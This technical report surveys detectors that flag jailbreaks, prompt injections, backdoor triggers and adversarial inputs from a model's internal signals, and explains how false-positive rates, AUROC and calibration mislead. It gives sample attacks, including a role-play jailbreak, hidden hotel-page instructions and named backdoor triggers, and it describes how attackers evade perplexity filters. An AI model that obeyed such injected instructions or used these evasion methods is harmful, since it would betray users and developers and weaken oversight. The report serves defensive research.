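# Detecting manipulation of AI systems from anomalies in their internal signals, and the problem of false positives

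## What is being detected, and how a detector is judged

People can manipulate an AI system by giving it an input designed to make it act against the intent of its developer or user. For example, a chatbot might answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse, or an assistant summarising a web page might follow an instruction hidden in the page. One family of defences looks for such inputs by examining the model's internal signals, which are the intermediate quantities it computes while processing an input. A detector compares these signals with those that normal inputs produce and raises an alarm when the difference is large. But many legitimate inputs are also unusual, and a detector that flags too many of them is useless however many attacks it catches.

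In AI policy, "manipulation" often means AI systems manipulating people. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), for example, lists "harmful manipulation" among the systemic risks in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Detectors of anomalous internal signals deal with the opposite case, in which the AI system is the one being manipulated.

### Four kinds of manipulation

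*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for NIST, the US standards agency, contains a glossary of attacks, four of which matter for these detectors.

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model to produce something it would otherwise refuse to produce. For example, a school might run a homework tutor with instructions never to give away final answers. A pupil asks it for a short play in which a careless tutor reads out the answer to question 4, and gets the answer. The user is the attacker here, and the attack defeats the developer's intent.

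In a prompt injection, the instructions are in material that the model reads on someone's behalf. For example, a hotel's web page might contain white text on a white background telling any AI assistant to praise the breakfast. A traveller who asks an assistant to compare hotels never sees this text, but the assistant reads it and praises the breakfast in its comparison. The attack works because the application joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt and passes both to the model as one string. Vassilev and colleagues call this kind of injection "indirect". They also count as prompt injection overriding instructions that a user types in directly, which overlaps with jailbreaking.

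A backdoor trigger works only on a model that has already been tampered with, for instance by adding altered examples to its training data. The NIST glossary gives the example of an image classifier that produces the attacker's chosen label whenever a square of white pixels appears in the picture. The classifier behaves normally on every other picture. The trigger has to be rare in ordinary use, because otherwise it would go off by accident and reveal the tampering. An anomaly detector may be able to exploit that rarity.

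An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has modified, often very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong even though nobody has tampered with the model itself. For example, a vision system might read an altered stop sign as a speed limit sign. Some jailbreaks are also adversarial examples, such as those that combine a forbidden request with a string of odd tokens that an optimisation program found by trial and error.

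### What there is to read inside a model

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In every layer an attention step brings in information from the earlier tokens, and a small network known as a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, does further processing. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the update for token $t$ at layer $l$ as

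$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l}(x_t) + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(x_t)$$

so each layer adds something to the vector it received. The vector $h_t^l$ is the token's activation at that layer. After the last layer the model turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

Phi-3.5-vision, a fairly small model from Microsoft, represents each token with 3,072 numbers in each of its 32 layers, or about 98,000 numbers in total. Many detectors read only the numbers for the last token of the prompt, because attention lets that position draw on everything before it. Other detectors use attention weights, token probabilities, or gradients, which measure how the model's parameters would have to change to make a given output more likely.

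Attackers can easily change the wording of a prompt. A filter that looks for improbable strings of text will catch a suffix of gibberish, but not a fluent, persuasive rewrite of the same request. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) justifies reading the model's internal signals instead on the grounds that they may keep information about malicious intent even after the attacker has reworded the prompt.

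Translation is a fairly clean test of that idea because it changes the words but keeps the meaning. In *OMNIGUARD*, Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, English sentences and their translations into other natural languages and 20 ciphers, such as base64. At each layer, they measured how much more similar the vectors of a sentence and its translation were than those of two unrelated sentences. The gap was widest at layer 57 of 81 for natural languages, and much smaller at every layer for ciphers. They then trained a classifier on the layer-57 vectors to recognise harmful prompts. Its accuracy averaged 86% across 53 natural languages and 73% across the ciphers. The traces therefore survive rewording, but apparently only to the extent that the model can interpret the new wording.

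Zhou and Shi (2025), in *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer*, ran 100 normal queries and 100 jailbreak queries through Llama-2-7B-chat, an older Meta model, and counted the neurons in each layer whose activation exceeded 0.2. In one attention layer, the jailbreak queries activated 13.2 times as many neurons as the normal queries. In some other layers, the normal queries activated more, by a factor of up to 11.6.

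Those differences are large, but their cause is unclear. The normal queries came from a set of everyday instructions, while the attacks were harmful requests with optimised suffixes attached. The gap could therefore have come from the topic, the harmfulness of the request or the strange string at the end.

### Manipulative form and harmful content

Detectors often fail to separate whether an input has the form of a manipulation from whether the thing it asks for is harmful. The two are independent, so there are four combinations. The two underlying questions in the table are sample prompts from *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025), which presents BELLS, a benchmark for safety filters built along these two axes.

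| | Harmless request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain form** | "What should I do if I am bitten by a snake?" | A question about how to track a person's location in secret |
| **Manipulative form** | The snake-bite question, inside a role-play that tells the model it has no rules | The tracking question, inside the same role-play |

Harmless requests in jailbreak form (the lower left cell) may well occur when people paste a jailbreak template they found online in front of whatever they ask next. Developers also produce such prompts on purpose. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) describes a training set with all four types, which includes these prompts so that the model does not learn to refuse based on form alone.

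Benchmarks differ on how to score harmless requests written in jailbreak form. Mariaccia and colleagues saw no consensus and left them out of their score. BELLS-O, the successor benchmark, labels them benign because it judges prompts by harmful intent. This choice greatly affects the results. On these prompts, Waibl and colleagues measured a median false-positive rate of 50.4% for specialised filters, against 14.2% for general-purpose language models asked to judge harm. These systems mostly read text rather than a model's activations, but detectors that read activations face the same labelling problem. A perfect detector of jailbreak wrappers would flag every one of these prompts, so under BELLS-O's convention its false-positive rate on them would be 100%. Anyone comparing published rates needs to know how these prompts were labelled.

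Conversely, a prompt injection may contain nothing harmful. An injected instruction to praise a hotel breakfast is illegitimate only because of who gave it, so a model checking for harmful content can easily miss it. In the BELLS-O tests, PIGuard, a dedicated injection detector, caught 92.1% of injections and flagged 0.3% of benign inputs, while no general-purpose model caught more than 69.2% of injections. Waibl and colleagues note that they had prompted the general-purpose models to look for harm and that a prompt about injection might narrow the gap.

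The distinction also appears in activations. Zhao and colleagues recorded the activations of three open chat models at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the fixed tokens that the chat format adds after it. At the first position, requests mostly grouped by whether they were harmful, regardless of whether the model went on to refuse them. At the second position, they grouped by whether the model refused. Certain jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely in place, which makes the first position attractive to a defender. *HARC* (2026) reports the same structure in five model families. The finding also helps with hard legitimate requests, which are permitted requests that resemble forbidden ones. "How to kill the lights in my room?" contains an alarming verb, and a model may refuse it even though its activations at the first position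 place it among the harmless requests.

A detector that reads harmfulness therefore tests an input's content. An anomaly score does not directly test either form or content. It measures how far an input's internal signals lie from those of normal inputs, and that distance can be large because of the input's form, its content, or something unrelated to manipulation, such as being written in Icelandic.

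### From signal to response

*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) describes a detector whose steps from activations to a visible result are easy to follow. The prompt goes through the model once, before the model writes any answer, and the detector records the activations of the last token in a range of layers as its signal. It compares this signal with a reference set of stored examples to produce a score. If the score is at or above a threshold, the detector flags the input as malicious.

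Developers also use examples to set the threshold, but not the ones used to build the score. They run a separate set of benign examples, the calibration set, through the finished scoring procedure and choose a threshold that flags no more than a chosen share of them. Azov and colleagues used a labelled validation set for this and allowed one benign input in a thousand to be flagged. The share flagged among new benign inputs, called the realised false-positive rate, can exceed that target. With settings tuned for Phi-3.5, it was five in a thousand on their test set.

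How to respond to a flagged input is a separate decision. The system may refuse the request, pass the input to a slower and better check, or log it for a human reviewer. A false alarm affects the user very differently in each case, and none of the usual measures of detector quality reflect this difference.

### The measures

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 inputs, 100 are attacks and 900 are benign. A detector flags 90 of the attacks and 9 of the benign inputs.

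| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| **Benign inputs** | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| **Total** | 99 | 901 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all inputs that are manipulative, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of manipulative inputs that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that it flags, here 9 of 900, or 1%. The TPR and FPR at a given threshold make up the detector's operating point. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate.

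Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are manipulative. The detector raised 99 alarms and 90 were right, so its precision is 91%. For a person working through the alarms, this is the most important measure and the easiest to misread. TPR uses only the attack row of the table and FPR only the benign row, so neither depends on how common attacks are. Precision uses both rows, so it falls as attacks become rarer, even if the detector stays the same.

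Some papers report accuracy, the share of all inputs that the detector gets right. Here it is 981 in 1,000, or 98.1%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would still score 90%. Zhou and Shi report an average accuracy of 98.54% for jailbreaks. Readers cannot tell from that figure alone how many of the errors are missed attacks and how many are false alarms.

TPR is limited because it counts attack prompts, many of which fail. Tehabsim and colleagues manually checked 40 answers that the HarmBench test had marked as harmful and found that only 3 met a stricter standard of actionable harm. They therefore use TPR to measure attacks detected and make no claim about harm prevented.

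The most common measure in research on these detectors is AUROC, the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves from strict to lax. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign input. A value of 0.5 means the scores are no better than chance, and 1.0 means every attack scores above every benign input. AUROC does not depend on the choice of threshold or on the base rate.

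That makes AUROC convenient for comparing scoring methods, but it indicates rather little about performance at any one operating point. The test above has 90,000 possible pairs of an attack and a benign input. The 90 flagged attacks all score higher than the 891 unflagged benign inputs, so the detector ranks those 80,190 pairs correctly. The 10 missed attacks all score lower than the 9 false alarms, so it ranks those 90 pairs incorrectly. The table doesn't show how the remaining pairs are ranked, so it is compatible with any AUROC from 0.891 to 0.999.

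Conversely, a detector with a high AUROC can still miss most attacks at a given threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with those of stored benign and malicious prompts. On Llama-2, it had an AUROC of 0.942 against one attack family (attacks built by the same technique, in this case a template with an optimised suffix). At a threshold meant to flag 5% of benign inputs, it caught only 11.4% of those attacks. Nearly all the rest scored just below the threshold. Lowering it slightly allowed MTK to catch every attack, but raised the realised FPR from 5.4% to 7.6%. The released attacks all shared one underlying request, which might have explained why their scores were so close together, so the researchers built a second set with 850 different requests. MTK caught 11.2% of these at the original threshold.

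## Scores built from normal behaviour alone

A developer can build a detector from benign examples alone. The developer models where the internal signals for a set of benign inputs usually lie, and the score measures how far a new input's signals fall outside that region. Because such a detector doesn't rely on known attacks, it might catch attacks invented after it is deployed. A detector that also trains on known attacks may learn only what those attacks have in common.

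The approach assumes that when a model behaves anomalously, its internal signals are statistical outliers among those of normal behaviour. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) state this as a hypothesis in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. An attack whose signals look ordinary breaks that assumption and gets a low score, while unusual legitimate requests still get high ones.

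### Mahalanobis distance

Suppose a detector reads two numbers from a model for each input. Among normal inputs both numbers average 0, but the first has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1. A new input gives the point (4, 2). Straight-line distance from the average treats the two numbers alike, even though a value of 4 is much more surprising in the second than in the first. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. Its square is

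$$d^2(x) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the normal inputs and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. If they are uncorrelated, the formula divides each squared deviation by its variance and adds the results, which gives 16/4 + 4/1 = 8. The point (2, 4) is just as far from the average in a straight line, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is 17.

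The distance also depends on the correlation between the two numbers. If they usually rose together, with a correlation of 0.8, the squared distance of (4, 2) would be only 4.4. If one usually fell as the other rose, with a correlation of −0.8, it would be 40.

When the normal inputs follow a two-dimensional normal distribution, cut-offs can be looked up in statistics textbooks. The squared distance is above 5.99 for 5% of normal inputs and above 9.21 for 1%. A detector would flag the uncorrelated example, which has a squared distance of 8, at the 5% cut-off but not at the 1% cut-off.

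These cut-offs do not work for real activations. A single layer of Phi-3.5-vision has 3,072 dimensions, so its covariance matrix has about 4.7 million separate entries to estimate. With fewer reference examples than dimensions, the estimated matrix has no inverse and the distance cannot be calculated. One remedy is to measure distance only along the few directions in which normal inputs vary most. For language models, *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) instead uses Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage, which blends the estimated matrix with a simpler one so that the result can be inverted reliably.

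Small errors also add up over thousands of dimensions. Under the textbook assumptions, the squared distance of a normal input in 3,072 dimensions averages 3,072, and a cut-off that flags 5% of normal inputs is about 3,202, only 4% higher. If the true variances were all 5% larger than the estimates, about 61% of normal inputs would exceed that cut-off.

Activations also do not always follow a normal distribution. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, plotted activations from the first layer of a language model and saw distinct clusters that matched none of the categories in the experiment. A single mean and covariance describe such data badly, because an input in the empty space between two clusters can lie close to the overall mean and get a low score. For these reasons, developers generally use the distance only to rank inputs and set the threshold using a calibration set.

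The method came to language models from image classifiers. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) computed a mean for each class of image and one covariance matrix for all classes. The score was the distance to the nearest class mean. They justified treating each class as normally distributed by showing that a standard classifier's output has the same mathematical form as the output of a model in which every class is normally distributed with a common covariance. This makes the assumption plausible for trained features but does not prove it.

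On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the detector caught 95.8% of the adversarial examples made by CW, a strong attack, while flagging 5% of normal images. The best earlier method caught 82.9%.

The distance alone accounts for only part of such results. In a separate test, the detector had to distinguish CIFAR-10 pictures from photographs of house numbers. Using only the final features, it caught 54.5% of the house numbers at the same false-positive rate. This rose to 96.4% when the researchers nudged each image slightly towards its nearest class before scoring it and combined the distances from several layers. They chose the weight of each layer by training a small classifier on validation samples, so the full detector wasn't built purely from normal data. However, they report that the detector maintained its performance in detecting unfamiliar images when tuned on normal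 images alone, and that tuning on one simple attack also worked for three more complex ones. The detector is still used for comparison, for example in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026).

A chatbot's prompts don't fall into a fixed list of classes, so the designer has to decide what counts as normal. *Revisiting JBShield* counts both harmless prompts and plainly worded harmful requests as legitimate, and reports that the distances of its own adversarial prompts are well separated from those of both groups. The detector therefore looks for manipulative form and relies on the model to refuse harmful content.

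### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. Four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 have a perplexity of 2.8, as if the model had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens at each step. Four tokens with a probability of 0.001 each have a perplexity of 1,000. The model learned what ordinary text looks like during training, so a developer needs no reference set to compute the score, only examples from which to choose a threshold.

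Averaging can hide a short burst of gibberish in a long prompt. If a prompt has 90 fluent tokens with a probability of 0.1 each, followed by 10 odd ones with a probability of 0.0001 each, its perplexity is only about 20, compared with 10 for the fluent part. A windowed filter cuts the prompt into chunks of, say, 10 tokens and flags the prompt if any chunk's perplexity is too high. In this example, the last chunk has a perplexity of 10,000.

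*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested perplexity filters against jailbreaks with optimised suffixes, which were then new. Each suffix consists of about 20 tokens that an optimisation program picks for their effect on the model's answer, whether or not they make sense. The filter's threshold was the highest perplexity found in a list of plainly worded harmful requests. On five open models, at most 1% of the attacks passed the basic filter and none passed the windowed one.

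The filters did worse on ordinary instructions. Across the five models, the basic filter flagged an average of 6.3% of them and the windowed filter 8.9%. On one model, the windowed filter flagged 16%. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to drop one benign query in ten, but saw some value in sending flagged prompts to another defence. In the same year, Alon and Kamfonas also found that relying on perplexity alone could produce many false positives, according to *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of attacks on generative models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that code, web addresses and mathematics all tend to have high perplexity.

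An attacker who knows about the filter can also penalise high perplexity during optimisation. When Jain and colleagues applied a mild penalty, nearly all the attacks passed the basic filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. A stronger penalty made the jailbreaks ineffective. It was evidently hard to find text that was both fluent and effective with the optimisers of 2023.

Other kinds of attack don't have this difficulty because their text is already readable. In Google's tests on Gemini, a perplexity filter examined e-mails the model had retrieved, some containing injected instructions. The filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable strings but poorly against one that wrote readable text. The tokens in a fluent instruction are about as probable as those in ordinary prose, so the score contains almost no trace of the attack.

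Backdoor triggers show the same split. Zhou and Shi tested ONION, a defence that deletes words whose removal makes a text much less surprising. At its most aggressive setting, it eliminated 97.6% of backdoors triggered by the invented word "BadMagic" but only 76.4% of those triggered by the phrase "Discussing OpenAI". It also deleted 22% of the words in the prompts.

### Isolation forests, neighbours and reconstruction error

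An isolation forest relies on outliers being easy to separate from everything else, and makes no assumption about the shape of normal data. Suppose five reference inputs have the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 on some feature. A random cut between 1 and 20 has an 84% chance of landing between 4 and 20, which isolates 20 in one step. Isolating 2 takes at least two cuts, one on each side.

To build a tree, the algorithm takes a random sample of the reference set, picks a feature at random, and cuts the data at a random value of that feature. It then repeats this on each side until every input is alone or the tree reaches a maximum depth. After building many trees, it sends a new input down each of them and averages the number of cuts $\bar h$ on the way. The usual score is

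$$s = 2^{-\bar h / c}$$

where $c$ is the average number of cuts to expect for a sample of that size, about 10.2 for 256 inputs. An input that takes 10.2 cuts scores 0.5, and one that takes only 4 scores 0.76. All the cuts fall within the range of the reference set, however. In the example above, a new input with the value 200 would therefore get exactly the same score as one with the value 20.

Other methods use an input's nearest neighbours in the reference set. The local outlier factor compares how crowded the space is around the input with how crowded it is around those neighbours. A value near 1 is normal, and a value well above 1 means the input is in a less crowded area than its neighbours. Because the comparison is local, the method handles separate clusters better than one that uses a single mean and covariance.

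*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) introduced MTK, which also uses neighbours. At each layer, MTK ranks its stored benign and malicious prompts by how close they are to the input, notes where the nearest benign ones fall, and tracks those ranks across layers. A benign prompt should stay close to other benign prompts throughout, while a jailbreak drifts away from them. The final outlier detector trains only on rank sequences from benign prompts. The paper reports that on Llama-2, MTK caught 95% of attacks while flagging 5% of ordinary benign prompts. In the tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, however, it missed most of one attack family. A detector can therefore perform very differently across attack families even when its final step is trained without attacks.

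To compute reconstruction error, the developer trains a small network, called an autoencoder, to compress normal activations into fewer numbers and then restore them. The score is the squared difference between the original activations and the restored version. It should be higher for unfamiliar activations, because the network has learned the regularities of normal ones and should restore others badly.

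Suppose two features are nearly equal in normal inputs. A compressor can store only their average and restore both features from it. The point (3, 3.2) comes back as (3.1, 3.1), with an error of 0.02. The point (3, −3) breaks the pattern and comes back as (0, 0), with an error of 18. But the point (300, 300) comes back with no error, even if it is far from everything in the reference set. Reconstruction error measures how far an input departs from the usual relations between features, so an attack that exaggerates a normal pattern can have a low error.

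### EleutherAI's "quirky" models

EleutherAI compared many of these scores on the same tasks, in the most thorough test of normal-only detection in language models that this report describes. It was studying mechanistic anomaly detection, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2022. The aim is to notice when a model uses unusual internal processes to produce an output, without having to understand how the model normally works or guess what might trigger the unusual behaviour.

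The researchers needed models with a known hidden anomaly, so they fine-tuned Mistral 7B and later Llama 3.1 8B on sets of questions that each mentioned a character. The models learned to answer correctly when the character was Alice and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it was Bob, though that rule sometimes gave the right answer. Bob's name therefore works rather like a backdoor trigger. The experiments include no jailbreaks or injected instructions, so they bear on those attacks only by analogy.

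In an earlier version with only those two names, simple detectors had an average AUROC of 0.95, but a detector could do well just by detecting the name. The researchers therefore introduced 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The detectors were trained on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested on hard questions with twelve other names of each kind. This made detection harder on most tasks.

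The detectors read two main kinds of signal. One was activations. The other came from attribution patching, which estimates how much each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention step) affects the answer. It asks how the gap between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" would change if the head's output $a$ were replaced by its average $\bar a$. Running the model again for every head would be slow, so the method uses the gradient of that gap $S$ instead:

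$$\Delta S \approx (\bar a - a)^\top \frac{\partial S}{\partial a}$$

Some detectors scored inputs one at a time, using only normal examples for comparison. Others also had access to the whole test batch, but without labels showing which inputs were anomalous. The best of these used a "quantum entropy" score, which gives extra weight to directions in which the batch varies more than normal data does. Scoring a whole batch could suit a developer reviewing past logs, but not one who must stop a new attack the first time it appears.

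The table gives AUROCs for scores combined across all layers. The activation columns use Mahalanobis distance, the attribution column uses the local outlier factor, and the batch column uses quantum entropy. The Mistral figures come from EleutherAI's first update and the Llama figures from Johnston and colleagues.

| Task | Mistral, activations | Mistral, attribution | Mistral, activations and test batch | Llama 3.1, activations |
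|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 0.975 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 0.900 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.964 |
| City populations | 1.000 | 0.909 | 1.000 | 0.491 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.988 | 0.853 | 1.000 | 0.517 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.568 | 0.925 | 0.814 | 0.532 |
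| Sentiment of a text | 0.687 | 0.434 | 0.975 | 0.541 |
| Science questions | 0.595 | 0.642 | 0.637 | 0.365 |

On Mistral, the detectors were almost perfect on some tasks and close to chance on others. The science questions were accidentally flawed because nearly all the easy ones had the answer "true" and nearly all the hard ones had the answer "false". Every test question, normal or not, therefore differed sharply from the reference set. On Llama, the AUROC fell below 0.5, which means the normal inputs tended to look more anomalous than the quirky ones.

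High scores can also be misleading. On modular addition, Mistral barely learned to behave differently for Bob, yet the detector separated the two groups perfectly, apparently by picking up something about the prompts that had little to do with how the model answered.

Isolation forests with only 20 trees each did well on arithmetic when the researchers chose the right layer. On addition, the AUROC was 0.996 at the chosen layer but averaged 0.796 over all layers. The researchers chose that layer by its results on labelled test data, which a developer with only normal examples doesn't have.

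Activations beat attribution on seven of the nine Mistral tasks in the table, averaging 0.871 against 0.836. Clustering may explain the difference. In the plots for the population questions, normal and quirky inputs formed well-defined clusters in the middle-layer activations but much blurrier ones in the attribution estimates. Attribution patching also reduces each head to a single number, which probably discards information that a distance score could use. EleutherAI suspected that the estimates needed more sophisticated scoring than it had tried.

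Neither signal is consistently better. Attribution was far better at sentence implication. When Johnston and colleagues applied the local outlier factor to both signals, the two performed about equally on Mistral (0.850 for attribution, 0.846 for activations), while activations did better on Llama (0.762, against 0.730 for attribution). Combining the two signals brought no significant improvement. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of the attribution methods consistently outperformed activation-only baselines.

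Changing the scoring rule usually made little difference. On Mistral's activations, the results of Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers. The researchers also tried a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into a small number of active features, and counted the features that had never appeared in normal data. On Llama, the results of this count and Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.99. Most of the scores captured the same distinction, so combining several of them gives a developer little independent evidence.

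The separation between the normal and quirky activations mattered more. Johnston and colleagues measured it by dividing the squared distance between the two groups' centres by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. A developer can't compute the ratio in advance, though, because it requires examples of the anomaly.

On Llama, the two groups lay closer together. The model had failed to learn distinct behaviour on three of the non-arithmetic tasks, so a detector had little to find there. But it did learn distinct behaviour for populations and sentiment, and the Mahalanobis detector was still near chance on both. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* concluded that a model might develop practically important anomalous behaviour that the team's methods couldn't reliably detect, and the team gave the work a lower priority.

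### Adversarial images

EleutherAI also tried its detectors on adversarial examples for two image classifiers, one standard and one trained to resist such attacks. Mahalanobis distance on activations had an AUROC of about 0.8 on the standard classifier, depending on the layer, but did no better than chance on the robust one. Results for attribution patching varied greatly between layers on the standard classifier and were marginally better than chance on the robust one.

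An AUROC of 0.8 means that a normal image gets a higher anomaly score than an adversarial one in a fifth of all pairs, though the researchers described detection in image classifiers as relatively easy. Detection may have failed on the robust classifier because robust training teaches a model to respond less to small changes in an image. The attacks that still succeed may therefore disturb its activations less. If so, training a model to resist attacks could make the remaining ones harder to detect.

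None of these attacks was designed to fool both the classifier and the detector. In their review of earlier work on images, Jain and colleagues write that attackers have so far broken detectors of this type, even when the detectors' parameters were secret.

### Hidden-state forensics

Zhou and Shi report much higher figures for AbnorDetector, which uses a method they call hidden-state forensics. They report an average accuracy of 98.54% for jailbreaks, along with 94.73% for backdoors and 83.42% for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model produces without anyone manipulating it. Unlike detectors built from normal data alone, AbnorDetector uses a separate classifier for each problem, trained on labelled normal and abnormal examples.

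The detector has a full version, which uses the activation values in selected layers, and a light version, which uses only counts of strongly activated neurons. All three headline averages come from the light version, applied to half of the layers, and cover four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

For jailbreaks, the classifier trained on 400 normal queries and 100 attacks from each of four sources. The test used 100 new normal queries and 100 new attacks from each of the same four sources, so normal queries make up only a fifth of the average. Each set of 100 is also too small to measure a false-positive rate well below 1%. The light version flagged between 0 and 3% of normal queries, depending on the model. With a quarter of the layers instead of half, the rate rose to 9.6% on Llama 3.1 8B.

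The backdoor test used the same two triggers in training and testing, "BadMagic" and "Discussing OpenAI", so it measured whether the classifier could recognise triggers it had been trained on. The hallucination average combines widely different results. On two of the three question sets, accuracy was above 90% in most configurations, probably because each question came with background facts that a false answer visibly contradicted. On the third, TruthfulQA, which supplies no such facts, the light version averaged 56%, compared with 50% for guessing.

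Zhou and Shi also tested the light version on 200 jailbreaks from MASTERKEY, an attack generator not used for any of the training examples. On Llama-2, it caught 92% of them. The classifier had been trained on 400 jailbreaks of other kinds, so the result shows that what it learned from known attacks carried over to one new generator.

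## Scores that also use known attacks

Zhou and Shi's classifier detected most jailbreaks from a generator that had supplied none of its training examples, but a developer can't count on the same result with the next generator. A detector trained on attacks learns how those attacks differ from the normal examples in its training data. It can then ignore the many other ways in which legitimate inputs vary, and should separate known attack families from normal inputs more sharply than a score based only on distance from normal. But an attack that differs from normal use in some other way may get an unremarkable score.

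*Alert* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three settings for jailbreak detection, based on what the training data contains. In the full-shot setting, the training data includes every attack template used in the test. In the few-shot setting, it includes only some of them. In the zero-shot setting, the detector is trained on benign prompts and plainly worded harmful requests, then tested on harmful requests wrapped in templates that were not in the training data. A full-shot score of 95% mostly shows that the detector recognises familiar templates, and is weak evidence of how well it would detect new ones.

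### The linear probe

A linear probe takes the activation $h$ of one token at one layer, computes a weighted sum of its numbers, and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}$$

Logistic regression chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that $p$ is high for the labelled attacks and low for the benign examples. Suppose a probe takes two numbers and has weights (1.5, −0.5) and constant −1. An input at (2, 1) gives a sum of 1.5 and a score of 0.82. An input at (0.5, 1) gives −0.75 and a score of 0.32.

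An input at (20.5, 61) also gets 0.32, although it may be far from anything in the training data. A probe measures position along a single direction, so moving at right angles to that direction doesn't change the score. The Mahalanobis distance would flag such an input.

The direction also depends on whatever best separates the two sets of training examples, which may have nothing to do with manipulation. Azov and colleagues probably ran into this problem when they compared their detector with PIShield, a prompt-injection detector that applies logistic regression to the last token's activation. They fitted PIShield on their validation set and chose the layer and threshold that missed the fewest attacks while flagging at most one benign input in a thousand. On the test set, PIShield flagged every benign input.

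The benign text in that validation set consisted of 14,042 exam questions and 250 other prompts, and the text attacks were all jailbreaks. A probe can tell exam questions from jailbreaks by their format alone. The benign test prompts were of other kinds, such as general instructions and hotel reviews, so a probe that had learned to recognise exam questions would have flagged them as attacks. The best layer on the validation set was layer 1, which fits this explanation because layer 1 is close to the raw text. The result reflects the choice of examples more than PIShield itself, which might do far better with the training data its developers intended.

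Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, trained a separate classifier for each layer. They stacked the activations of many prompts into a three-way array (prompts by token positions by activation numbers) and approximated it as a sum of a few simple patterns. Each classifier took as input the weight of each pattern in a prompt. Benign and jailbreak prompts formed distinct groups, and the researchers report similar patterns across models, including base models, which have had no safety training, and a Llama model with its safety behaviour removed. The activations of a model that never learned to refuse are unlikely to reflect an attack on its rules, so some of the separation probably comes from the form of the text.

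Kadali and Papalexakis also caution that a layer can separate the two groups well without causing the jailbreak. They tried skipping the layers with the strongest jailbreak signal while the model was running. On the Llama model without its safety behaviour, this blocked 78% of jailbreaks and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of benign prompts.

### Nearest neighbours across layers

SALLIE, Azov and colleagues' own detector, replaces the single direction with a vote. Its reference set holds about 45,000 benign and 20,000 malicious inputs, including both text and images, with jailbreaks and prompt injections pooled into one malicious class. At each layer, the detector finds the $k$ stored activations most similar to the new input's activation and counts the malicious ones among them, $n_l$. The score is the average share over a range of layers $\mathcal{L}$:

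$$\bar p = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{l \in \mathcal{L}} \frac{n_l}{k}$$

With its text settings for Phi-3.5, SALLIE takes votes from 5 neighbours in each of 16 layers, or 80 votes in total. The threshold is 0.65, so it flags a prompt once about 52 votes are malicious.

Voting among nearest neighbours can handle attacks that form several separate clusters, which a single direction often can't. However, every input has nearest neighbours, even if it resembles nothing in the reference set, so the score for a new kind of attack depends on which stored examples happen to be closest.

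The developer has to choose the number of neighbours, the layers, the threshold and how far to compress the activations. Azov and colleagues compared three ways of doing so, each with one configuration for text and another for images:

- **Shared:** the same settings for every model, chosen using Gemma-3 and Phi-3.5.
- **Threshold-only:** the shared settings, but with a new threshold for each model.
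- **Fully calibrated:** all settings chosen anew for each model.

In each case they looked for settings that flagged at most 0.1% of benign validation inputs and missed as few attacks as possible.

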